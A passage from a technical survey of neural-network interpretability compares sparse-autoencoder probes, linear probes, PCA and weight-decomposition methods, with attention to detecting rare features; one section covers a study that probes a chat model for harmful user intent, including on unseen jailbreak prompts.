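- **Scarce data.** They varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples.
- **Class imbalance.** They varied the share of positives from 5 to 95 percent.
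- **Label noise.** They flipped up to half of the training labels. Flipped labels also spoil the validation data, so they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe.
- **Distribution shift.** They trained on eight of the datasets and tested on altered versions, for example with the text translated or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of data scarcity, imbalance or noise, and under distribution shift they usually did worse than logistic regression. The scarce-data result needs care because many methods had a perfect validation score on the smallest training sets. The researchers broke these ties in favour of SAE probes, so validation scores hardly affected which method was selected. They argue that the selection procedure does not explain the negative result, because the best SAE probe also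 lost to the best baseline in a direct comparison. They found the same on the language model Llama-3.1-8B in every condition they repeated, but they did not repeat the distribution shift tests.

A latent can fail under distribution shift. For example, a latent for mentions of living rooms separated English sentences containing "living room" from others with an AUC of 0.99. On sentences translated into French, its AUC was 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Testing it only on English would have suggested that it detected the concept.

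SAE probes beat the baseline on 2.2 percent of datasets when both read only the last token. Using each latent's highest value over the whole text raised that share to 19.6 percent, but the baseline still read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the baseline weight all the tokens, the share fell to 8.7 percent. Gallifant and colleagues had reported that SAE probes beat ordinary ones, but their ordinary probes also read only the last token. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), pooling alone may not explain the disagreement, because the two studies also differed in their latents, classifiers and baselines.

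Later work has changed this result very little. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) repeated the comparison on eight text-classification datasets, and probes on SAE latents and on raw activations had the same average score, 92.21. A method that solves a separate optimisation problem for each input, much as compressed sensing does, scored 92.38. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a dictionary design that beat older ones clearly on a standard benchmark but only marginally on the 113 datasets.

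These experiments provide little evidence about how well the methods detect rare features. The most unbalanced training sets had 5 percent positives, and AUC does not measure performance at any particular cut-off. The method with the higher average AUC could be better or worse at detecting a feature present on 1 token in 100,000.

The latents did help researchers inspect their data. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label for 25 percent of them. On those sentences, the latent did much better than logistic regression, which had been trained on the faulty labels. Logistic regression could also expose the problem, though, because the sentences labelled grammatical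 that it most confidently classified as ungrammatical were mostly ungrammatical.

### The harmful-intent study and its critics

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on one property of practical importance, whether a user's request is harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, which are text meant to trick a model into complying, and harmless prompts that quote harmful text, such as a request to count its words. They tested generalisation on other datasets, with jailbreaks that the probes had not seen.

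The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on its training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of this gap.

Part of the loss came from the SAE itself, because its reconstructions left out some of the information the probes needed. Smith and colleagues fitted linear probes to the SAE's reconstruction of each activation vector, which has as many dimensions as the original. On familiar test data, these probes had an AUC 0.002 lower than probes fitted to the original vectors, and on unfamiliar prompts it was 0.048 lower. The probes could use every latent at once, so a limit on the number of latents cannot explain the drop.

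The comparison also favoured the linear probe in one respect, because the team had used an SAE to find a flaw in the data. Among the latents that best separated the classes, they noticed one that responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected the data before fitting any of the final probes, so the linear probe benefited from the correction too.

Smith and colleagues took the result, together with other negative findings, as a reason to give SAE research lower priority. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that sparse probing does not test whether SAEs decompose activations well. He argued that it tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false even if the SAE were perfect. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study, answered that he would not have been troubled if the SAE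 probes had performed only slightly worse. He took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because the model has no concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs are poor.

Commenters also objected that a linear probe learns the researcher's definition of harm from labels, while a latent might track a slightly different notion that the model uses. The latent would then score worse on the benchmark but still be the better guide to the model's behaviour. Another objection was that a network might represent a concept with one or two features at some layer but only diffusely at the single layer tested. A dense probe can combine many weak signals there, but a probe limited to a few latents cannot. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, so the objection applies to their design, though nobody in the exchange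 had measured how much it matters.

Peng, Movva and colleagues suggest in *Position* that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but still good at discovering unknown ones, which would reconcile the evidence. This fits the results above. If a researcher can name a property and collect a few hundred good examples, a linear probe is the better detector in nearly every published comparison.

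### When a probe fits too well

A probe can also err in the opposite direction, by detecting a property that the network does not use. A linear probe can fit random labels on a few thousand examples, so high training accuracy is not evidence that the network uses the property. Accuracy on new examples is better evidence, but memorisation can raise that too. For example, a probe that memorises each word's usual part of speech will do well on new sentences, whatever else the activations contain.

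Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe memorises. A control task gives each distinct word the same random label everywhere it occurs. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A small neural-network probe scored 97.3 percent on part-of-speech labels and 92.8 percent on the control task. Linear probes had similar accuracy on the real task and higher selectivity. Accuracy and selectivity can also lead to different conclusions about the network. In the language model ELMo, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy, but the second gave much higher selectivity.

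The method assumes that the activations hold no information about the control labels, but they encode the word's identity, which a capable enough probe can map to any label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a learned prompt as the probe, so the language model did the labelling. This probe scored 74 percent on the random control labels. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although it ranked best on the paper's other tests.

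A control must also preserve any shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed states from different positions in a model's written reasoning to separate successful states from failed ones. Some positions succeed more often than others, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate. All 50 real probes outperformed the control.

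A mismatched control can make selectivity hard to interpret. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) includes tasks where the probe predicts statistics of short word sequences, and no sequence appears in both the training and test data. The control probe cannot predict the random values assigned to sequences outside its training data, so it does worse than always predicting the average, and its score is negative. Selectivity, the real probe's score minus the control's, is then higher than the real probe's own score.

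Voita and Titov proposed an alternative in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed for the probe. Memorising random labels takes a large probe or many examples, so it needs more bits even if the final accuracy is high. Their method therefore treats the number of examples a probe needs as evidence about the representation.

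None of these measures shows that the network uses the information the probe detects. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that models learn to encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with 74 percent accuracy on trials the model had answered wrongly. Chance was about 2 percent.

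Amnesic probing (Elazar et al., 2021) tests whether a model uses the information a probe relies on. It removes that information and measures the effect on the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked SAE latents once by how closely they matched a probe's weights and once by how strongly they affected the model's true-or-false answer. The two rankings overlapped only weakly.

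In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions between probe accuracy and causal effect. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the image that contained objects, but changing the activations there did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing them altered the answer, although probes read the count poorly.

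## Low-rank decompositions of activations and of weights

PCA and weight decompositions both work without labels. Recent weight decompositions also test whether the network's output depends on each part they find, which a linear probe cannot show.

### Principal components and variance

PCA starts from the covariance matrix, a *d* × *d* table of how each pair of entries in the activation vector varies together across the sample. This table determines the variance along every direction. Because the components must be at right angles, PCA would return only 4,096 components for the idealised layer's million features.

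Because its components must be at right angles, PCA can miss features even when a layer has as many dimensions as features. In the two-dimensional layer, "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the two features are equally common and independent, the first component lies midway between them, has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each, and accounts for 80 percent of the variance. The second component lies along the difference between the features and has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with each, ignoring sign, so the two components span the plane but neither matches a feature.

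A feature's rank in the list depends on how much variance it contributes. A feature that has strength *s* on a share *p* of tokens and 0 elsewhere has variance *ps*² − (*ps*)² = *p*(1 − *p*)*s*². This is largest when the feature is present on half the tokens and falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. "This text is in English", present on 99 percent of tokens, contributes the same variance as a feature of equal strength present on 1 percent.

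In the idealised layer, the target feature contributes a variance of 0.00001. Interference contributes 0.0244 along the same direction, about 2,400 times as much.

### The threshold at which a direction emerges

If interference were perfectly uniform and the sample unlimited, the first component would still point along the target, because even a tiny excess of variance would break the tie. In a finite sample, some directions vary more than others by chance. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché identified in 2005 how large an excess has to be to stand out from this chance variation. Suppose the noise has variance σ² in every direction and one feature adds to it along its own direction. When *d* and *n* are both large, the first component carries information about the feature's direction only if

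$$p(1-p)s^2 > \sigma^2\sqrt{d/n}$$

Below this threshold, the first component is almost perpendicular to the feature. Above it, their cosine similarity rises gradually from zero. Solving for *n* with the idealised layer's σ² of 0.0244 gives the smallest sample at which the first component begins to align with a feature of size 1.

| Frequency | Variance contributed | Activation vectors needed | Occurrences among them |
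|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.25 | 39 | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0099 | 25,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 2.4 million | 2,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 240 million | 24,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 | 24 billion | 240,000 |

Detecting a feature that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many vectors. The feature's size has an even stronger effect, since halving it multiplies the required number of vectors by 16.

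In the same layer, a labelled probe that uses the difference of averages reaches a cosine of 0.71 with 100 positive examples, however rare the feature is. PCA would need about 490,000 occurrences of the feature to reach the same cosine, twice the number in the table. The probe needs fewer because its labels identify which vectors to average, whereas PCA has to find the direction from the variance of all the vectors together.

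The formula uses the feature's frequency in the sample, which a researcher can change. If half the texts contain the feature, about 480 texts would give a cosine of 0.71, compared with 400 for the difference of averages. But a researcher who can assemble such a sample already knows what the feature is and which texts contain it, and could fit a probe instead.

### Where the noise is not uniform

The formula assumes noise of equal variance in every direction, which the idealised layer does not quite have. Its noise consists of a million features whose directions happen to crowd together in some places, so even with unlimited data, the variance across directions would range from about 12 percent below the average to 13 percent above it. Against this uneven noise, a feature of size 1 stands out only if it is present on at least about 1 token in 600. The last three rows of the table are therefore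 lower bounds that hold only for perfectly uniform noise. In the idealised layer, PCA would never find the target feature in those rows, however large the sample.

Variance in real layers is much less uniform. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer with 1,152-dimensional layers trained on gene activity in about 30 million single cells. In each layer, the 50 leading axes from a singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives the principal components if the mean is subtracted first, accounted for 31 to 38 percent of the variance. They would account for about 4 percent if variance were uniform. In such a layer, the leading components describe whatever dominates the activations, and a feature of ordinary size is mixed with others in much later components.

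Activations at successive tokens of a text also resemble each other, so a million tokens from a thousand documents carry less information than a million independent vectors, and the required sample is even larger.

Kendiukhov also compared the SVD axes with SAEs, which he trained on each of the model's 18 layers with 4,608 latents per layer and 32 active at a time. Of the 82,525 latents that fired on held-out data, only 189 had a decoder direction with cosine similarity above 0.7 to any of the 50 leading axes in their layer. The first layer had the most matches, 41, and most of the later layers had between 2 and 13.

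Most of this gap arises because there are far fewer axes than latents. Even if each of the 50 axes matched one latent in every layer, there would be only 900 matches, or about 1 percent of the latents. The 189 actual matches are about a fifth of that, and in the first layer the axes and the dictionary largely agree. The total of 82,525 latents does not measure how many features the model has, because it adds up 18 layers and the number per layer is close to the dictionary size Kendiukhov chose. He nonetheless concludes from it that the model represents at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions. The SAEs explained 77 to 85 percent of the variance and the axes explained 31 to 38 percent, but this comparison is uneven because an SAE can choose a different 32 latents for each token, while the 50 axes stay fixed.

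Kendiukhov checked whether the 20 genes that most activate each latent were over-represented in any category of five biological databases. They were for 52.5 percent of the latents that matched no leading axis, but for only 14.3 percent of those that matched one. In this model, the directions with the most variance were less likely than the others to correspond to known biology.

PCA also does poorly at detecting concepts that researchers name in advance. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues that tests concept detection on Gemma 2 models, the first principal component was one of the weakest detectors and did much worse than the difference of averages. A likely reason is that texts usually vary most in something other than the concept, such as topic or style.

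Some researchers run PCA and then fit a labelled probe to the leading components, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for one of their baselines. This reduces the number of weights to fit, but it discards any part of a feature that lies outside those components. In the idealised layer, keeping the top 410 of 4,096 components would preserve about a tenth of the target feature's squared length, so the feature would stand 2 standard deviations above zero instead of 6.4.

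### From singular values to mechanisms

SVD can also decompose a weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices with mutually perpendicular input directions and mutually perpendicular output directions. The number of these rank-one matrices is at most the rank of the weight matrix, which cannot exceed its number of rows or columns. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses the toy network of Elhage and colleagues to show why this is too few.

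The matrix that compresses five features into two dimensions has two rows and five columns, so SVD splits it into at most two rank-one matrices. But it is also the sum of five rank-one matrices, each holding one column and zeros elsewhere. Each column is the direction that the network writes for one feature, so on an input with one active feature, the network needs only one of the five matrices. Braun and colleagues call these five matrices the network's mechanisms, and their method tries to find such mechanisms without knowing them beforehand.

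Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts that must add up to the original weights. Each part is a complete set of weights for the whole network, but training pushes most of these weights towards zero. As few parts as possible should be necessary on any one input, and each part should be as simple as possible, meaning low rank and confined to few layers. The parts don't have to be perpendicular.

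At every training step, the method estimates how much each part contributes to the output. It does this using gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each weight. It keeps the highest-scoring parts, up to a number the researcher sets in advance, and runs the network with only those. Training then adjusts the parts to make the reduced network's output match the original network's.

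In two toy networks with known mechanisms, the parts the method found pointed almost exactly along the true columns but were about 7 to 11 percent too short. The method was brittle on the network with five features in two dimensions. It worked there only after Braun and colleagues changed how they calculated the contributions, which did not help in other networks.

The method also found a part for each function in a network that computes 100 simple functions, one for each input, with only 50 neurons. Removing half of the parts while keeping the ones responsible for the current input barely changed the output. Removing the responsible parts as well raised the error sharply. Some parts also carried a fragment of a second function, more often when the network's neurons were spread over two layers.

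### Learned importance and random ablation

Attribution-based decomposition has two practical weaknesses. Each part takes as much memory as the whole network, and the researcher has to guess how many parts are active at once. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, redesigned the method to avoid both. It works as follows:

1. Each weight matrix is a sum of rank-one parts, $U_1V_1^\top + U_2V_2^\top + \dots$, and there may be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Part *c* measures how far the incoming activation vector points along $V_c$ and writes that amount along $U_c$.
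2. A very small auxiliary network takes this measurement and predicts the part's causal importance *g* on the current input, a number between 0 and 1.
3. Training multiplies each part by a random number between *g* and 1, and runs the network with the resulting weights.
4. Training adjusts the parts and the auxiliary networks so that the output matches the original and the parts add up to the original weights. A penalty pushes every *g* towards 0.

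A part with an importance of 0 can run at any strength from fully off to fully on, so it can keep that importance only if the output hardly changes across that range. A part with an importance of 1 always runs at full strength. An importance of 0.95 means removing up to 5 percent of the part does little harm. The penalty discourages high importance, so a part should have it only on inputs where the network needs the part.

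The random strengths matter because two parts can cancel each other. Removing both would leave the output unchanged, so a test that switched off all the unimportant parts together would wrongly count both as unimportant. Random strengths usually remove more of one part than of the other, so the output changes.

Each part's vector $V_c$ acts as a probe, its importance determines whether the part fires, and $U_c$ is the direction it writes. In the toy networks, $U_c$ should match the direction of a feature. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the true columns and their closest parts, and the ratio of their lengths. In two of the networks, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix in the middle.

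| Toy network | Attribution-based: cosine, length ratio | Stochastic: cosine, length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an extra matrix | did not recover the mechanisms | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an extra matrix | did not recover the mechanisms | 1.000, 1.031 |

The extra matrix tests whether a method finds several mechanisms where there is only one. All five features pass through the matrix, but it does the same thing to each, so it contains one mechanism of rank two. The stochastic method split it into two parts that were active on every input, and allowing more parts did not increase that number. The two parts are not individually meaningful, because any other pair with the same sum would work equally well. An SAE-like method, by contrast, could keep reducing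 its training loss by adding more and more specific latents.

Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure beforehand what the true mechanisms of the output matrix were in the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons. Attribution-based decomposition had split that matrix into about 100 parts, one for each function. The stochastic method returned 50 parts that were all active together, which amounts to a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the earlier result was wrong because the number of active parts was badly chosen. The two methods had agreed on the input matrix, but the quality of the fit was the only basis for choosing between their results for the output matrix.

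The stochastic method is still sensitive to the weight of the penalty on importance. If the weight is too low, a single input activates many parts. If it is too high, the importances fall well below 1, the single mechanism in the output matrix splits into roughly one part per function, and the network's output becomes less accurate. In the networks with two and three layers, the result also varied with the random starting point. Even so, the stochastic method was easier to tune than the attribution-based method, which recovered the mechanisms only for a very narrow range of settings. A researcher who didn't know the true mechanisms would have to choose the penalty weight based on the reconstruction error and the number of active parts.

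### Scaling to a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to the four-layer language model that Shi and colleagues describe in their survey. Instead of setting every strength at random, they had an optimiser choose some of them to damage the output as much as possible. Of 38,912 available parts, 9,972 stayed in use, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. The survey's count may be lower because it uses a different cut-off. The model used an average of 205 parts per token.

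Setting the remaining parts to damaging strengths, rather than only switching them off, makes a large difference to which parts count as important. In the web edition of their work, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) trace the prediction of "her" after "The princess lost". Six parts alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the original model's 0.586. Under the most damaging strengths for the remaining parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. It took 150 parts to make the prediction reasonably robust to such strengths. A test that only switched the other parts off would have missed the 144 additional parts, which suppress rival predictions.

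The decomposition also loses some of the model's ability. With every part running, the prediction loss was 2.72, close to the original 2.71. With only the parts of non-zero importance, it rose to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12 percent of its training. Some of what the network learned later is therefore missing or damaged when the other parts are off. The figures do not show whether the increase comes from losing many rare mechanisms or from small errors in common ones.

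### What targeted decomposition reveals about merging

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the mechanisms that a chosen set of inputs uses. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts and a catch-all, which is the matrix minus those parts. On the chosen inputs, training removes whatever amount of the catch-all does the most damage, so the rank-one parts have to reproduce the output by themselves. On ordinary text, the catch-all stays on. The importance penalty also applies to rank-one parts that fire on ordinary text, so mechanisms that the chosen inputs never use end up in the catch-all.

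On the toy network with 100 functions, a decomposition for three chosen inputs recovered exactly the three corresponding parts. This worked with as few as 5 available parts, whereas decomposing the whole network takes at least 100.

They then decomposed the four-layer language model on two inputs, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with the standard Python abbreviations "np" and "pd". This decomposition had 77 active parts. The full-data decomposition used at least 1,708 parts on the same two inputs, about 22 times as many.

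The smaller count was not random, since two runs from different starting points gave similar parts, especially in the directions those parts read. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed each prompt separately, 69 of the 77 parts had a close match in at least one run. Of these, 18 had a match only in the numpy run, 19 only in the pandas run, and 32 in both.

They attribute much of the difference to merging. Suppose the full network has one part that writes a direction *A* and another that writes *B*, and on the chosen inputs the first always fires with strength 2 and the second with strength 3. Their combined output is always 2*A* + 3*B*, so a single rank-one part that writes 2*A* + 3*B* reproduces it exactly. The two parts can be told apart only on inputs where they fire separately or in different proportions, and two prompts of three tokens each contain few such cases.

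The number of parts therefore depends on the data as well as on the network. Two prompts gave 77 parts, a collection of CSS (the code that sets the appearance of web pages) gave 1,638, and general text gave 9,972. A linear probe has the same limit when a feature always occurs with the same other features in the labelled examples.

Merging does not make the parts arbitrary. In a 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 parts for the same two prompts, some of which mattered for only one prompt. Removing those parts destroyed that prompt's completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. They also exchanged the output directions within two pairs of parts, and the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", although training had not optimised for this exchange. Parts from an earlier approach, which trained on the two prompts alone,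 reproduced the completions but disrupted predictions on other text when removed.

Merging also occurs when the data are broad. Two rank-one parts add up to another rank-one matrix if they read the same direction or write the same direction, and the importance penalty does not favor separating them if they fire on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical example in which layers only 21 neurons wide store 64 circuits. Only one circuit is active at a time, and each group of eight shares its input or output neurons, so eight parts, one per group, score as well on the importance penalty as 64 separate ones. In their language model, they also saw signs of parts that did one job when the incoming activation pointed along their reading direction and an unrelated job when it pointed the opposite way.

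Their remedy is an extra penalty that grows slightly faster than a part's frequency of use, so that one part with two roles is penalized more than two parts with one role each. This does not fully solve the problem. The web edition describes a part on the pathway from "princess" to "her" that fires on female names and words about women, but also in other, often scientific, contexts. A detector built on that part would have low precision.

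In a LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter expected the method to have a related difficulty separating circuits in the same layer that are used on every token, or circuits that are always used together.

### What happens to a rarely used mechanism

The training objective disadvantages rare mechanisms less than PCA does. Suppose the network uses a mechanism on a share *p* of tokens, and weakening it there at random increases the output error by *D*. If the mechanism's part has an importance of 1 on those tokens, the penalty adds a fixed β to the loss on each of them, or *pβ* on average over all tokens. If its importance is 0, the output error adds *pD* on average. The frequency *p* cancels out, so keeping the part lowers the loss whenever *D* is larger than β, however rarely the network uses the mechanism. A feature can therefore contribute almost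 no variance and still get a part, while a feature that the network represents but never uses gets none.

This describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach. The first obstacle is that rarely used mechanisms have few examples. Vigouroux and Sharkey's run on CSS code processed about 1.6 billion tokens, in batches of 32,768. A mechanism used on 1 in 100,000 of those tokens would have occurred about 16,000 times. At 1 in 10 million, it would have occurred about 160 times, which gives training little opportunity to shape a part for it and teach the auxiliary network when to activate that part.

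Rarity also weakens the protection against merging, because Bushnaq and colleagues' extra penalty counts a part's uses within one batch. Two mechanisms that each occur on 1 token in 100,000 both appear in only about 8 percent of batches of that size. In the other batches, the penalty is the same whether they share a part or have separate ones. Averaged over all batches, the incentive per use to separate them is about a sixth as strong as it is for two common mechanisms. Rare mechanisms that share a reading or writing direction are therefore the most likely to end up in one part.

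Requiring the parts to add up to the network's weights has the opposite effect. A mechanism's weights are present at every training step, even when the current batch does not use them, so some part has to contain them. In the 2026 decomposition of the language model, however, a remainder holds whatever the parts leave out. A penalty keeps this remainder small, but a mechanism with small weights can still stay there. In targeted decomposition, the catch-all takes every mechanism that the chosen inputs do not use, so the method cannot find those mechanisms.

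No experiment described so far directly measures whether a decomposition loses the rarest features in a mixed set. The toy networks drew all their features from the same distribution, so they cannot show this. The closest evidence comes from Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, who decomposed the language model with half, one, two and four times the original number of available parts and found that the number in use stayed about the same. They take this as evidence that the method does not split mechanisms into ever finer pieces, which SAEs often do. The number in use would also stay the same if extra parts did not help training find rare mechanisms. Their count included only parts that fire at least once per million tokens, so it would have excluded any rarer mechanism.

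The decomposition can miss frequent mechanisms too, if the network has a backup for them. When two mechanisms produce the same result, the penalty is lower if the decomposition keeps only one. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network that copies a number in two separate attention layers, each sufficient alone, and the decomposition missed many of the parts involved. To look for this problem in real models, they removed each part once from the full model and once from a model made of only the active parts. A part that matters in the second case but hardly matters in the first probably has a hidden backup. They found some signs of hidden backups for the CSS code, but none for the numpy and pandas prompts. The test detects only the small fraction of parts whose backup compensates almost completely, so it cannot give the total number of missing mechanisms.

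## Which features a sparse autoencoder gives a place in its dictionary

A feature's frequency affects whether a sparse autoencoder gives it a latent. The researcher fixes the number of latents before training, so a latent used for one feature is unavailable for another, and learning a rare feature lowers the training loss very little. In a weight decomposition, by contrast, a mechanism's frequency cancels out of the tradeoff between the benefit of giving it a separate part and the penalty for doing so.

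### What a latent saves

The SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* minimise this loss, averaged over activation vectors:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j \, \|v_j\|$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt vector, $f_j$ is the value of latent *j*, $v_j$ is its decoder direction, and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The penalty includes the length of $v_j$ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty without changing $\hat{h}$, by making the values smaller and the directions longer.

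If the dictionary has no latent for a feature of size *s*, and no other latent reproduces any of its direction, the reconstruction is missing a piece of length *s* whenever the feature is present. This adds *s*² to the squared error on each of those tokens, and *ps*² to the average over all tokens if the feature is present on a share *p* of them. A latent that fires on exactly those tokens, with the right direction and value, removes this error, so it reduces the average error by *ps*² before counting the sparsity penalty. Halving a feature's size shrinks this reduction as much as making the feature four times rarer.

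For a rare feature, *ps*² is also the variance that determines its rank in PCA. But PCA can detect the feature only if that variance stands out from all the interference along the same direction, while a sparse autoencoder can give the feature a latent as long as this reduces the loss more than using the latent for another feature would.

The penalty reduces the saving. A latent with value *f* leaves an error of (*s* − *f*)² and adds a penalty of λ*f*. Their sum is lowest at *f* = *s* − λ/2, where the net saving is *p*(*s* − λ/2)². If *s* is below λ/2, the best value is zero, so the latent would never fire, however common the feature was.

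The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries used λ = 5, with activation vectors rescaled so that their average squared length was *d*. With the same settings in the idealised layer, λ/2 corresponds to a size of 0.39. The table shows how much a latent would reduce the loss in that layer for each of four features.

| Frequency | Size | Squared error saved per million tokens | Net saving after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
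| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 90 | 68 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 25 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |

The feature of size 0.1 would get no latent, even though it is a hundred times more common than the target feature and so causes as much squared error. Sonnet's layer may differ in width and number of active features, so 0.39 only illustrates the penalty.

Many newer SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the *k* latents with the highest values on each input. These latents keep their full values, but the latent for a small feature fires only if fewer than *k* others have higher values.

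Leaving out a rare feature barely changes the loss. In the idealised layer, activation vectors have an average squared length of 100, and leaving out the target feature adds 0.00001 to the error, one ten-millionth of that average. A good reconstruction score is therefore no evidence that a dictionary contains any particular rare feature.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as allocating latents to features. It assumes that each latent responds to only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular parts of the space. The average loss is then a sum over features of each feature's frequency *p* times a loss that depends only on how many latents the feature has. For a feature that is either absent or present at size 1, that loss is 1 with no latent and λ with one, so the first latent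 reduces the average loss by *p*(1 − λ) and a second reduces it no further.

The best dictionary therefore gives one latent to each of the *m* most common features. If features also differ in size, it gives latents to the *m* features with the largest net saving. The model assumes that features are perpendicular, which cannot be true in superposition. Absorption also violates the model, and Michaud and colleagues accepted both simplifications.

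### Why training is slow to find rare features

The allocation describes the best possible dictionary, and training may stop well short of it. If a latent fires on the right tokens but its decoder direction is slightly wrong, each occurrence of the feature produces a correction proportional to *s*², and averaging over all tokens multiplies this by *p*. A rare or small feature therefore produces a weak learning signal, and representing it also reduces the loss only slightly.

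Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, calculated how much this slows training. They held the latents' activations fixed and compared how long ordinary gradient descent takes to correct the same fraction of the error in different directions. The slowest direction takes longer than the fastest by a factor of at least the ratio of the highest frequency to the lowest. If frequencies range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, that factor is at least 10,000.

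Most SAEs train with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients. This helps, but Vafaii and colleagues show that, in a simplified version of the problem, the ratio is still at least the square root of the frequency ratio, or 100 in this example.

The loss above does not correct a latent that never fires, because its value is zero on every token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls a latent dead if it did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens. About 2 percent were dead in the dictionary of 1 million latents, 35 percent in the dictionary of 4 million and 65 percent in the dictionary of 34 million. Some dead latents might be working detectors for very rare features. A latent that fires on 1 token in 12 million would have a 43 percent chance of not firing in the sample.

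### The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

The same study was the first to measure how common a concept must be to get a latent in a large model. To test whether a dictionary covered a concept, the researchers gave Sonnet a short prompt naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents with the highest values on the last token. Sonnet described what each latent fires on, and a human rater judged whether any of the descriptions specifically picked out the concept. The 60 percent figure for the London boroughs came from this test.

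The test can miss a latent that ranks sixth or has a poor description. Sonnet can list the boroughs, but its middle layer, the only one the researchers studied, may not represent each of them when the name appears. The missing 40 percent is therefore good evidence of gaps in the dictionary but only a rough measure of their size.

The researchers then related coverage to frequency, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and counted how often that name appeared, with a space on each side, in text similar to the SAE's training data. The count is imperfect because it includes other meanings of a name, such as "lead", which usually doesn't refer to the metal.

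In all three dictionaries, more frequent concepts were more likely to have a latent. The probability followed an S-shaped curve and passed 50 percent at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of alive latents.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Alive latents | 1 divided by alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
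| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but its threshold is only about 11 times lower, because most of the added latents are dead. After the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the three curves nearly coincided, and the threshold was similar for all four categories. They extrapolate that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents.

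Fewer than 300 of the 12 million alive latents were active on an average token, so the average latent was active on at most 1 token in 40,000. That is far more often than the names of concepts at the threshold appear. Part of the difference is probably because latents also fire on descriptions and related text that don't contain the name. Because the measured threshold is based on counts of the name, it may be lower than a threshold based on every token where the feature is present.

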